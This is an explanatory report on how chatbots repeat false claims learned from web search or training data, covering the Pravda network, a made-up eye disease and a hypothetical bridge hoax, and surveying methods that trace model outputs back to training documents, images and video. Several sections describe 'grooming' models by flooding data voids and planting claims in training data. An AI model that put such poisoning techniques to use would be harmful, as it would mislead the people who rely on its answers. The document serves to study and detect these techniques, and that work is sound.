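Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors, because several chatbots got the same questions wrong and none made up web addresses. But a leading question could push several chatbots toward the same wrong "yes". Gemini's answers to the same question also differed in 17% of comparisons, against 3 to 4% for the other chatbots, which suggests it had no firm basis for either answer.

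Several differences could explain the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots on more stories. Alyukov and colleagues criticize it for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also object that it chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted some claims as repeated even though the chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. Nobody outside NewsGuard can tell how much these choices affected its result without the full prompts and answers. The Harvard study's materials are public, but it covers a narrow set of claims.

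Some claims also became easier to check over time. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) lists no Pravda citations for the question whether Volodymyr Zelensky banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the same claim and linked to fact-checkers.

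The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest, because grooming can exploit data voids. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots would do best to publish on subjects that nobody else covers. Lawfare describes how a narrative repeated across fringe websites can fill such a void and then appear in AI answers. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could target data voids on purpose, but doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject.

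They also argue that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. That doesn't seem right for grooming through training data, which should also work best on obscure claims. And a model could learn a claim from a Pravda article without citing the article. Both teams tested chatbots connected to search, so neither result shows whether Pravda's articles have changed what the models learned in training.

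### An invented eye disease

Bixonimania, a made-up eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens, is a harder case to trace. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it to show students how language models get their information. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Copilot was calling the disease "intriguing and relatively rare", and Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real.

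The papers contained obvious signs that they were fake. They acknowledged funding from the Lord of the Rings, and at least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". A system that receives only a passage about symptoms would not see either clue, but nobody has shown that this happened.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she had training data in mind, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training. The timing fits search better. For a model to learn about the disease in training, its developer would have had to collect the pages, train on them and release the model within a few months. That is possible but fast, while a search engine can find a new page within hours. Neither account describes a test with search switched off, so it remains uncertain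 whether the chatbots picked up the disease through training or search, and the route may have differed between them.

The conversations she describes do resemble a data void. When she listed only the symptoms, the chatbot suggested common problems such as allergies and conjunctivitis. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue light, which left very few conditions that could fit.

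### When the search returns a fabricated picture

The hot-dog and Pravda tests involved text, but a search can also return pictures. A search engine may find a photograph through its caption and the article around it, so a fabricated picture on a well-ranked page is likely to be selected. Some systems instead use a contrastive model to match the pictures themselves with the query. In such a system, a convincing fake of the ruined Alder Bridge would rank high in a search for "Alder Bridge collapse", perhaps above a real but blurry photograph.

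If ten websites have copied a fake picture, a search for the picture itself may return all ten, and a model could mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

Retrieved articles can also mislead a model about a real photograph, as they sometimes did in the test by Tonglet and colleagues. Google's spam policies cover images and videos, but a fake can comply with all of them. There is much less evidence on how often chatbots retrieve fabricated pictures than on how often they accept pictures from users.

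### Telling a retrieved claim from a learned one

The most direct test is to ask the same question in two new conversations, one with search on and one with search off. If a chatbot reports the collapse only with search on, the claim almost certainly came from a page it found. If it reports the collapse both times, it probably learned the claim in training, though it may also have found it online. If it reports the collapse only with search off, the search probably corrected something the model had learned.

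"When did the Alder Bridge collapse?" invites a date even from a model with no information about the bridge, so "What do you know about the Alder Bridge?" is a better question. Asking about other small bridges that nobody has reported as fallen also helps. If the model answers that five out of twenty of them collapsed, its answer about the Alder Bridge may be a guess too.

Dates can sometimes show whether a chatbot learned a hoax in training or found it through search. If a model's training data end in January 2026 and the hoax first appeared that May, the model cannot have learned it in training. The relevant date is when the false report first appeared, which may be much later than the date it gives for the event. Germain's test is a clear example, because no developer retrains and releases a model within 24 hours of a blog post. Gizmodo blames companies for feeding unchecked web pages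 into their models, but the short delay suggests that the chatbots used search. With an older hoax, it is harder to tell, because a model could have learned it in training or found it through search.

A chatbot's citations are useful but less reliable than they look. Germain warns that the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the information, and Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. A model may have generated the answer from its training data and added a link that seemed relevant. To check a citation, the reader has to open the page, find the claim and see when the page was published. Even if the claim is there, the model might have given the same answer without the page, so this check works best together with the search-off test.

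Someone who controls the retrieval system can also remove a single page from the results. If the answer then no longer mentions the collapse, it depended on that page. If the answer still mentions it, the claim may also come from a copy of the page or from the model's weights.

### How a retrieved falsehood could become a learned one

Developers collect training data from the web, so a false page can enter the next training set whether or not a chatbot has ever repeated it. If a chatbot does repeat it and people copy the answer into articles, forum posts or student essays, the next model may be trained on several documents that look like separate sources but all go back to one page.

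There is evidence for parts of this chain. Chatbots repeat false claims from web pages, and people republish those claims. Osmanovic Thunström describes a peer-reviewed paper that cited one of her preprints and treated bixonimania as an emerging condition. She suspects that academics increasingly rely on AI tools without reading their sources, but it isn't clear that this happened with this paper. The finetuning experiments show that models can come to believe a plausible claim after training on enough documents that assume it.

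It is still conjecture that any particular falsehood has passed from a web page to a chatbot's answer, then to new web pages, and then into the weights of a later model. To show this, researchers would need to know what the later model was trained on and distinguish copies of the claim that came from chatbots from those people made without chatbots. They would also need to find that the model asserts the claim with search switched off.

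Corrections can spread the same way. Most news articles about bixonimania and the hot-dog contest explain that both are fake, so a model trained on those articles would probably learn that they are hoaxes. An obscure fabrication gets no such coverage. If only people who believe the Alder Bridge hoax write about it, a later model can learn only their version.

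## How can a claim be traced to the text a model was trained on?

Suppose a model with search switched off says that the Alder Bridge collapsed on 3 May, and its developer wants to know where the claim came from. The developer can look for training documents that state the claim, or for documents that caused the model to make it. These are often different, because a model may learn nothing lasting from a report that states the claim, and may arrive at the claim from articles that never mention the bridge.

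If the training data are open to inspection, researchers can quickly search them for documents that state a claim, and this works fairly well. Estimating which documents caused a model's answer is much harder, and the methods that can handle very large training sets agree only weakly with the results of retraining a model.

### Searching the training data

The simplest search is for the model's own words in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data. For the largest version, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

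The tool starts by finding every stretch of the model's answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence, begin or end in the middle of a word, or form part of a longer match. Many matches are stock phrases that don't help identify the source, so the tool multiplies together the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long and unusual. For each stretch, the tool fetches up to ten documents, then merges any overlaps. It then ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score that counts the words a document shares with a query and gives rare words more weight.

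Reading through trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues sorted the data in advance. They listed every position in the data, ordered alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the software finds where the phrase would go in the list, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The longest match must then be in one of the two neighbouring entries. Tracing an answer of average length (458 tokens) takes about 4.5 seconds.

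For most documents from pretraining, a user can also see the address of the original web page, which helps with fact-checking. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. An article headed "No, the Alder Bridge has not collapsed" might quote the hoax's exact sentence, and the tool would then list the article as a match.

Exact matching also fails when someone rewords the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with changed variable names. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than another search method on a ranking measure, because each new name broke the match. Replacing "collapsed" with "gave way" on a news website would also break the match.

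Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used a looser search followed by a reading step. They worked with nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on 97 million web documents. For each of several thousand questions, BM25 fetched 100 documents and a program checked whether any contained the answer. A language model then read the text around the answer to judge whether it answered the question.

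Of the questions that people had typed into Google, 73.9% had a document with the right words in it, but only 66.2% passed the reading step, so about one match in ten was a coincidence. For example, one question asked who had won a college basketball title. The answer was South Carolina, but the search found a page that mentioned South Carolina only as the winner of a single game.

The search seems to have missed little, since a nanochat model answered only 0.8% of the Google questions without a supporting document. But even the best nanochat models gave the exact answer to only about 25% of the questions that had one. In all but the smallest models, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with one to five. So a developer who finds a single report of the bridge collapse still doesn't know why the model repeats it.

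### Removing documents and retraining

A developer could test whether a document caused an answer by removing the document, retraining the model from scratch and asking the same question. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls the effect of this removal the gold-standard definition of a document's influence. If the probability of the model answering "collapsed" fell from 60% to 5%, the document had a strong influence on that answer. But testing every document this way would take one training run per document, and a pretraining set can contain billions.

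The test can also underestimate a page's influence when other pages repeat the same claim. Suppose ten websites carried the hoax. Removing one of the ten pages leaves nine, so the model will probably still report the collapse. The test would then assign almost no influence to each page, although together they caused the claim.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, deals with this by averaging a document's effect over every possible smaller training set, including those without the other nine pages. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an exact solution in principle, but it needs 2ⁿ training runs for n documents, which is more than a billion runs for thirty documents.

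Removing all ten pages at once is more practical if a search has already found them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence*, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and another on the same text without the examples that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern.

They concluded that the examples had taught the fact if the full model gave the correct sentence a higher probability than every incorrect alternative, and the model trained without those examples did not. For the bridge, the developer might compare "The Alder Bridge collapsed on 3 May" with the same sentence for other dates. Even this test can mislead, because training involves chance, such as in the order of the documents. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the effect of removing a single example depends heavily on such differences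 between runs.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Most research on training data attribution, which means estimating which training examples caused an output, tries to predict the effect of a removal from a model that already exists. The usual starting point is the influence function:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here q is the query, a question together with the answer being traced, and z is a training document. L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. The gradient ∇L is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The ᵀ turns the first list from a column into a row so that it can be multiplied by what follows.

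H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. A large number on the diagonal of H means that the rest of the training data strongly constrain the corresponding weight.

The formula comes from increasing document z's importance in training by a small amount ε, which would shift the best values of the weights by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss, which is −ε times the influence score. A positive score therefore means that giving the document more importance would make the answer more probable. Some researchers put a minus sign in front of the formula because they report the change in loss instead.

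Take a model with only two weights. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), document A's gradient is (2, 0) and document B's is (0, 1). Without H, the scores are

A: 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2

B: 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

so A looks twice as influential. Now suppose H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse has ¼ and 1 on the diagonal, and the scores become

A: 1 × ¼ × 2 + 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.5

B: 1 × ¼ × 0 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 1

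The order reverses because document A's stronger pull is on a weight that the other training data hold almost in place, while B's weaker pull is on a weight that moves easily.

Like the training loss, the formula takes no account of whether a document is true.

The formula also can't be applied directly to a large model. For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method replaces H with something simpler. The derivation assumes that training has settled at a point where any small change to the weights would raise the average loss. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates.

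### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) reports the first quantitative test of such methods on factual claims, a task the researchers called fact tracing. They finetuned mT5, a Google language model, on sentences from Wikipedia summaries, labelled with the facts they state. They then picked facts that the model got wrong before finetuning and right afterwards, assuming it had learned them from the sentences that state them.

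One test compared BM25, which doesn't use the model, with TracIn, which leaves out H and adds up products of gradients from several points in training. A method scored 1 for a fact if a correct sentence came first in its list, ½ if the first correct sentence came second, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.78, and the best version of TracIn averaged 0.62.

On invented facts about numbered objects, TracIn instead outscored BM25, 1.00 to 0.88. The same object might appear as "entity-4" in one sentence and "IV-entity" in another, so BM25's word matching helped less.

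For each fact, though, the methods had to rank only the correct sentences and about 300 others. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) repeated this small test with *TRAK* (2023), a later gradient method, which scored 0.40. When TRAK had to rank all 19.6 million sentences, its score fell to 0.001.

They developed TrackStar, a method that can search an entire pretraining set. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on 365 million web passages. For every passage, they computed the gradient, corrected it with an approximation of H and compressed it to about 65,000 numbers. They also scaled all the gradients to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients otherwise dominated the results. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. To trace an answer, they computed its gradient and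 compared it with all the stored ones.

Researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts. They checked whether any of the top ten passages it retrieved for each fact stated that fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability after one step |
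|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that moved the model towards the answer. In a related test, even Wikipedia sentences with the right labels raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

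The second measure somewhat favours TrackStar, because TrackStar chooses passages using the same gradient that moves the weights in a training step. The measure also shows what a passage would add to the finished model, which may differ from what it contributed during the original training. Still, the result makes sense given the passages TrackStar ranked highest. When the model answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from Germany, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top passage described another Alemayehu, a professor in California.

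Some of these passages are probably noise, but others suggest that the model was guessing from names and common patterns. Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers and found a passage that supported the answer for 28.5% of them, often because the question had more than one right answer. A much larger share of the retrieved passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model often guessed.

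This gives the developer another possible explanation for the Alder Bridge claim. If a search finds no report of a collapse, and the most influential passages describe other bridges that fell in May, the model may have made up the claim from accurate news, in which case there would be no hoax to delete.

Today's models may be more likely to learn a fact from passages that state it. As Chang and colleagues trained larger models on more text, the passages that TrackStar picked became more likely to state the fact.

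### Why long documents hide the evidence

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts to find out why gradient methods fail. They taught Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, that certain made-up functions always return a fixed value. In a separate task, they taught it rules for sorting objects, such as which queue a stalled vehicle should join. The model could have learned these facts only from the researchers' documents.

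They varied one property of the training set at a time. They stated each fact in 1 to 50 differently worded documents, and in some runs they added distractors, which copied the form of the test question but concerned an irrelevant function. If N documents stated a fact, a method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in its top N.

With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents for the functions, and EK-FAC, which uses a more detailed approximation of H, found 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Distractors reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. No gradient method exceeded 32% on the sorting rules. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name and each rule had its own vocabulary.

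These results are discouraging for anyone tracing a hoax, since a successful hoax appears in many versions. But Yu and colleagues found two causes that they could largely fix. One was that the usual score combines all the tokens in a document, although only a few state the fact. If a long round-up of local news mentioned the Alder Bridge in one sentence, hundreds of words about football and parking would outweigh that sentence in the score.

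The other cause was the loss itself. As in the earlier caption example, the pressure that training puts on a word shrinks as the model's probability p for the word grows. Yu and colleagues express this by comparing the ordinary loss, −log p, with an alternative called negative log-odds:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log [p / (1 − p)])

If the model has learned to give "collapsed" a probability of 0.99 in the hoax, the ordinary gradient for that word is only 1% as large as the alternative gradient. The word that states the claim therefore adds almost nothing to the score once the model has learned to predict it. Akyürek and colleagues had already suspected a problem of this kind, which they called saturation.

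Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with distractors, a simple comparison of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Limiting the tokens alone raised this to 30%, changing the loss alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

They also tested the new loss on the Wikipedia facts from Akyürek and colleagues. They deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. When they deleted the most documents, the fall grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. Counting only the top tokens made little difference here, and the researchers note that in practice nobody knows how many tokens to count. They tested only finetuned models and one-token answers, so the size of the improvement in pretraining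 is unknown.

### Documents that look right but lack the fact

BM25 works better when the question and the source share rare words. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces FakeWiki, a test designed to make this shortcut less useful. It contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist. The researchers trained nine open models on the articles and on rewritten versions of them, then asked five short questions per article.

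They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the questions. For the Alder Bridge, an anti-document might describe the arches and the river at length but never mention a collapse. A method that only looks for similar text would rank it highly.

The researchers then disguised the questions by replacing words with unrelated ones according to a code, putting the question inside a role-play, surrounding it with irrelevant text or asking it indirectly. The table shows how often a correct article or one of its faithful rewrites appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models.

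| Form of the question | Best of eleven text-search methods | Text search plus model activations | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced by a code | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

The method in the third column checks whether reading a document pushes the model's activations towards the words of the answer, and combines this with text similarity. Text similarity accounted for nearly all of the gain from combining the two. The ranking model in the last column is a small network trained on answers with known sources to tell the right articles from anti-documents and other similar texts.

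These improvements are useful, but the comparison leaves out obvious competitors. The eleven text-search methods didn't include BM25, which did so well in the other tests, and the researchers didn't test gradient methods. The ranking model also needed training on 80% of the articles, for which the researchers knew the correct source of every answer. A developer investigating ordinary web pages wouldn't have that information. Even the ranking model placed a correct article in the top ten for fewer than one in five indirect questions.

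FakeWiki tests whether a method finds the article that contains the answer. The researchers did not remove articles and retrain the models, and they caution that an article's high rank does not prove it caused the model's answer. Because the facts were invented, a model could hardly have learned them elsewhere, but it might have learned one from a rewrite of an article instead of the original.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

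Quirke and colleagues tested cause more directly by comparing four of the attribution methods in their library, Bergson, with 400 actual retraining runs. They finetuned GPT-2, a small, older model, on Wikipedia text, then repeated the finetuning with different parts of the data removed. For each run, they added up the documents' influence scores and checked how well the total predicted the model's loss on 50 test passages.

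A correlation of 1 would mean that a method predicted the order of the results perfectly. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. MAGIC works backwards through the entire training run to calculate how each example affected the final loss, so it needs a record of that run. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and approximates what happened in each. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model.

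The most accurate method is therefore hard to use on a model that someone else has already trained. TrackStar scores low partly because it compresses the gradients heavily, which also lets it search very large training sets. Despite the weak correlation, it can still help the developer choose documents to inspect, but the third document on its list may not have influenced the model more than the thirtieth.

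Attribution can work well when a team controls the training. Quirke and colleagues finetuned a model with seven billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity, and used an attribution method called MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retrained. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they deleted 10% at random.

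Results from pretraining are more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question. They also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

One way to sharpen the search is to subtract the influence on a similar but incorrect sentence:

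difference(z) = influence(z, correct sentence) − influence(z, incorrect sentence)

To trace the date of the supposed collapse, a developer could compare each article's scores for "The Alder Bridge collapsed on 3 May" and "The Alder Bridge collapsed on 9 June". An article about bridges in general should affect both sentences about equally, so the difference between its scores would be small. An article that gives 3 May as the date should score noticeably higher for the first sentence.

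*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of actually deleting or reweighting the examples. The method in *STRIDE* (2026) instead retrains on a limited number of data subsets, measures how each subset shifts the model's activations, and estimates the contribution of individual examples from these shifts. This bases the estimates on actual retraining, so the method can't avoid retraining altogether.

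### Using attribution to choose training data

A developer who finds the documents behind a false claim may want to use that knowledge in the next training run. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that the test of attribution should be whether it leads to better decisions about pretraining data. A list of influential documents applies to the model that produced it, so they want researchers to find out what those documents have in common, turn that into a rule for selecting data and try the rule on new data.

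Deleting ten web pages about the Alder Bridge would address only that story. A more general rule might give less weight to disaster reports that name no witness and link to no original source. The developer would have to check that this rule reduced false claims about other events without removing many short but accurate local reports.

Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language that shows why the check matters. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic context from common function words and isolated outlier tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens and penalised dense clusters of influential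 ones during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, and the model's fluency stayed within normal bounds.

Matlin and colleagues also warn that a document's past influence on a model doesn't determine its value for future training. The model may have since learned the same thing from many other sources, in which case removing the document from the next training set would change little. They accept that their position fails unless the data-selection rules researchers discover through attribution beat simpler selection methods when both use the same total compute, including the compute used to discover the rules. They report no new experiments.

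This seems a good standard for developers, who could spend the same money on ordinary filtering instead. It is less suitable for someone tracing a particular claim. A journalist investigating the Alder Bridge story could learn a lot from one web page, even if finding it didn't improve the next model.

### Following a document back to the event

Suppose the developer removes all ten pages and retrains the model several times, and the claim that the bridge collapsed no longer appears in any new model's output. That would be strong evidence that the pages caused the claim. It wouldn't help establish whether the bridge collapsed, because removing ten accurate reports could have the same effect.

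An influential document may not assert the claim. A fact-check that quotes the hoax in full could increase the probability of the quoted sentence, and so could a short story set on the bridge, so someone has to read the documents as well as rank them.

Reading the training documents can help verify a claim in ways that questioning the model cannot. The model has no list of the documents behind its answer, but a developer with searchable training data can compile one. The developer can compare the dates of the ten reports, look for shared phrases and mistakes, and check whether any of the writers visited the river or spoke to the highway authority. If nine of the pages copied a single anonymous post, the developer has found only one source for the collapse, however much the copies influenced the model.

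## Can learning be traced to images and video, or in models whose data are secret?

The attribution methods described so far work only on text and need access to the training data. They therefore can't trace a model's claim to a fabricated video of the Alder Bridge, and outsiders can't use them on most commercial chatbots, whose developers keep their data private. Researchers have traced generated pictures to training images with some success, and have started to do the same for video. But these methods apply to what a model draws, which may differ from what it asserts. Outsiders can rarely prove that a closed model was trained on a particular clip.

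### What changes when the source is a picture

Cropping a photograph, compressing it or adding a logo changes nearly every pixel value, so an exact search will miss the copy. A video also yields hundreds of slightly different stills. Investigators therefore have to search by similarity and treat all near-copies as one source.

A model might also learn more from several edits of one clip than from many copies of one still. Wen and colleagues found that varied photographs helped, but that accuracy started to fall after about 25 rounds when there was only one photograph of each person.

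A caption may contain the whole claim, so even if a captioned frame influenced the answer "3 May", the frame itself may have contributed nothing. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) separates the effects of image and caption in an image generator, using 94 training images that Stable Diffusion had memorised, 70 of them whole and 24 in part. It tests each image with its own caption, with another image's caption and with no caption. The difference between the results of the first and last tests measures how much the caption helps the model retain the image.

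A developer could try a similar swap with the bridge, putting the false caption under a photograph of another ruined bridge and recomputing the influence score. If the score barely changed, the model probably learned the claim from the caption.

Finally, a generated picture can resemble a training image that did not influence it. Ruined stone bridges look similar, so a model could draw something close to the fabricated photograph without having trained on it.

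### Making a model forget its own picture

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, call a set of training images influential if a model retrained without them can no longer produce the picture in question. They could estimate this by making the model forget each training image in turn and checking the effect on the picture, but that would take far too long. Instead, they make the model forget the generated picture and check which training images it now represents less well:

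θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(ẑ, θ)

score(z) = L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ)

Here ẑ is the generated picture with its prompt, z is a training image with its caption, θ is the model's weights, N is the number of training images and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇L(ẑ, θ) gives the direction that raises the loss on the generated picture. F estimates how much the other training images depend on each weight, so F⁻¹ keeps changes small in the weights they depend on most. If the loss on a photograph of a broken arch rises from 0.10 to 0.13, its score is 0.03. A photograph of a cat should score about zero.

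Wang and colleagues tested the method on a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the highest-scoring images, retrained the model from scratch and measured how much its loss on the picture rose. The table shows the average rise, in thousandths.

| Method of choosing the images | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.5 | 3.5 |
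| Most similar pixels | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Most similar captions | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Most similar visual features (DINO) | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Gradients (D-TRAK) | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning | 5.6 | 9.8 |

Removing random images raised the loss by 3.5, so only an increase beyond 3.5 is evidence of influence. With 500 images removed, the excess was 2.1 for images selected by unlearning and 1.3 for those selected by DINO, a network that compares how images look. Resemblance is therefore a reasonable first guess at influence, but it misses much of it. Unlearning wasn't clearly the best method, since removing the images selected by D-TRAK changed the pixels of the redrawn pictures more.

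Even the smaller test removed 500 images, or 0.4% of the training set, so it doesn't show that the method could pick out a single fabricated photograph. The method also scores each image separately, so it can miss effects that depend on several images together.

Unlearning took 2.28 hours per generated picture. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) cut this to about 19 milliseconds by training a small network to predict the rankings from an improved version of the method. Removing the 500 images the network ranked highest raised the loss by 5.3, compared with 5.8 for the 500 ranked highest by the improved unlearning method.

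They also applied the fast method to Stable Diffusion and a collection of 400 million captioned images. Retraining would have taken too much computation, so they tested only whether the fast method reproduced the slow one's rankings. It did this well only when it used information from the captions. Captions may have a large effect on what Stable Diffusion learns from an image, or the slow method may just rank images with similar captions higher.

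A developer could use these methods to investigate why a model draws the Alder Bridge in ruins. The methods don't explain why the model writes that the bridge collapsed, and models can often draw details they can't state.

### Tracing motion in video

*Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Motive, a method for finding the training clips that affect how things move in a generated video. Like the methods for text, it compares gradients, but if every pixel counts equally, static backgrounds tend to dominate the comparison. A clip of the Alder Bridge might then match a quiet video of the same river better than a video of a falling bridge.

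Motive therefore tracks the movement of each point and uses it to weight the loss:

motion loss = (1/F) × average of (W × error)

F is the number of frames, and the average covers all positions and frames. W ranges from 0 for the points that move least to 1 for the points that move most, so a falling arch counts far more than the riverbank.

Clip length can also distort the scores. Before Wu and colleagues gave all the clips the same number of frames, the scores correlated with clip length at 0.78, and the top matches for a floating object had little in common. Afterwards, the top matches showed waves, surfing and floating objects.

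Researchers tested Motive on 50 videos of ten kinds of motion, including free fall and explosions. They used it to choose 10% of a set of finetuning clips, then trained a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters on those clips. The generator scored 47.6% on a measure of how much movement its videos contain. It scored 41.3% after training on a random 10%, 42.0% after training on all the clips, and 43.8% when the selection method ignored motion. Seventeen people compared Motive's results with those of the version that ignored motion, and they preferred Motive's in 46.9% of cases and the other version's in 33.1%.

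These results show that Motive can choose useful clips for finetuning. Wu and colleagues didn't remove the clips to check whether the model stopped generating a particular video, or trace anything back to pretraining. Motive also finds clips with similar motion rather than clips of the same event, so for a generated video of the collapse, a genuine demolition clip might rank above the hoax.

### Which training pictures a model remembers

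Contrastive models such as CLIP can memorise training images too. To measure this, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri trained two models on separate sets of captioned images, A and B (*Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, 2024). They took a caption from set A and had each model find the closest matches in a third set of images, which neither model had trained on. They counted how many of the objects in the caption's original image also appeared in each model's matches.

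Suppose the fabricated photograph has the caption "The Alder Bridge, 3 May" and shows a crane, an ambulance, a boat, a dog and a lamp post. If model A's matches contain four of these objects and model B's contain two, the shares are 0.8 and 0.4. Model B never saw the photograph, so its score reflects what a model can guess from the caption and from other pictures of bridges. The gap of 0.4 suggests that model A remembers something about this photograph. A single gap could be luck, so they also calculated, over the whole of set A,

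gap = share of photographs where A finds more − share where B finds more

This figure would be about zero without memorisation. It was 9.2 percentage points for models trained on ten million pairs, and fell to 3.8 when the researchers hid 30% of the caption text during training. Memorisation also fell as the training sets grew from one million to 50 million pairs, but it varied widely between photographs. For those memorised most, the gap in the share of objects found could exceed 0.3. The models went through their training data 200 times, which probably increased memorisation.

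The test needs a second model and the original training data, so it doesn't work on a model that someone else has released. Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues replaced the second model with simpler ways to estimate what a model could guess from general patterns. They found that released open models typically memorise less overall than similar models trained on part of the same data.

*Captured by Captions* (2025) points out that counting objects ignores their arrangement, and instead measures memorisation from the model's output vectors. Arrangement matters for the Alder Bridge because pictures of it intact and fallen may contain the same objects. But all these tests measure what a model retains about a picture, and a contrastive model's output doesn't include claims that anything happened.

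### Can an outsider tell what a model trained on?

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text or image was in its training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss, or prediction error, which is usually lower on material it trained on than on similar new material.

Many published membership tests look accurate, but researchers dispute what they detect. *CheckMIABench* (2026) describes a popular benchmark that uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training examples and articles from 2023 onwards as new ones. A classifier that only counts words can tell the two groups apart without using the model, because the way people write has changed. A membership test can therefore score well on this benchmark just by recognising older articles.

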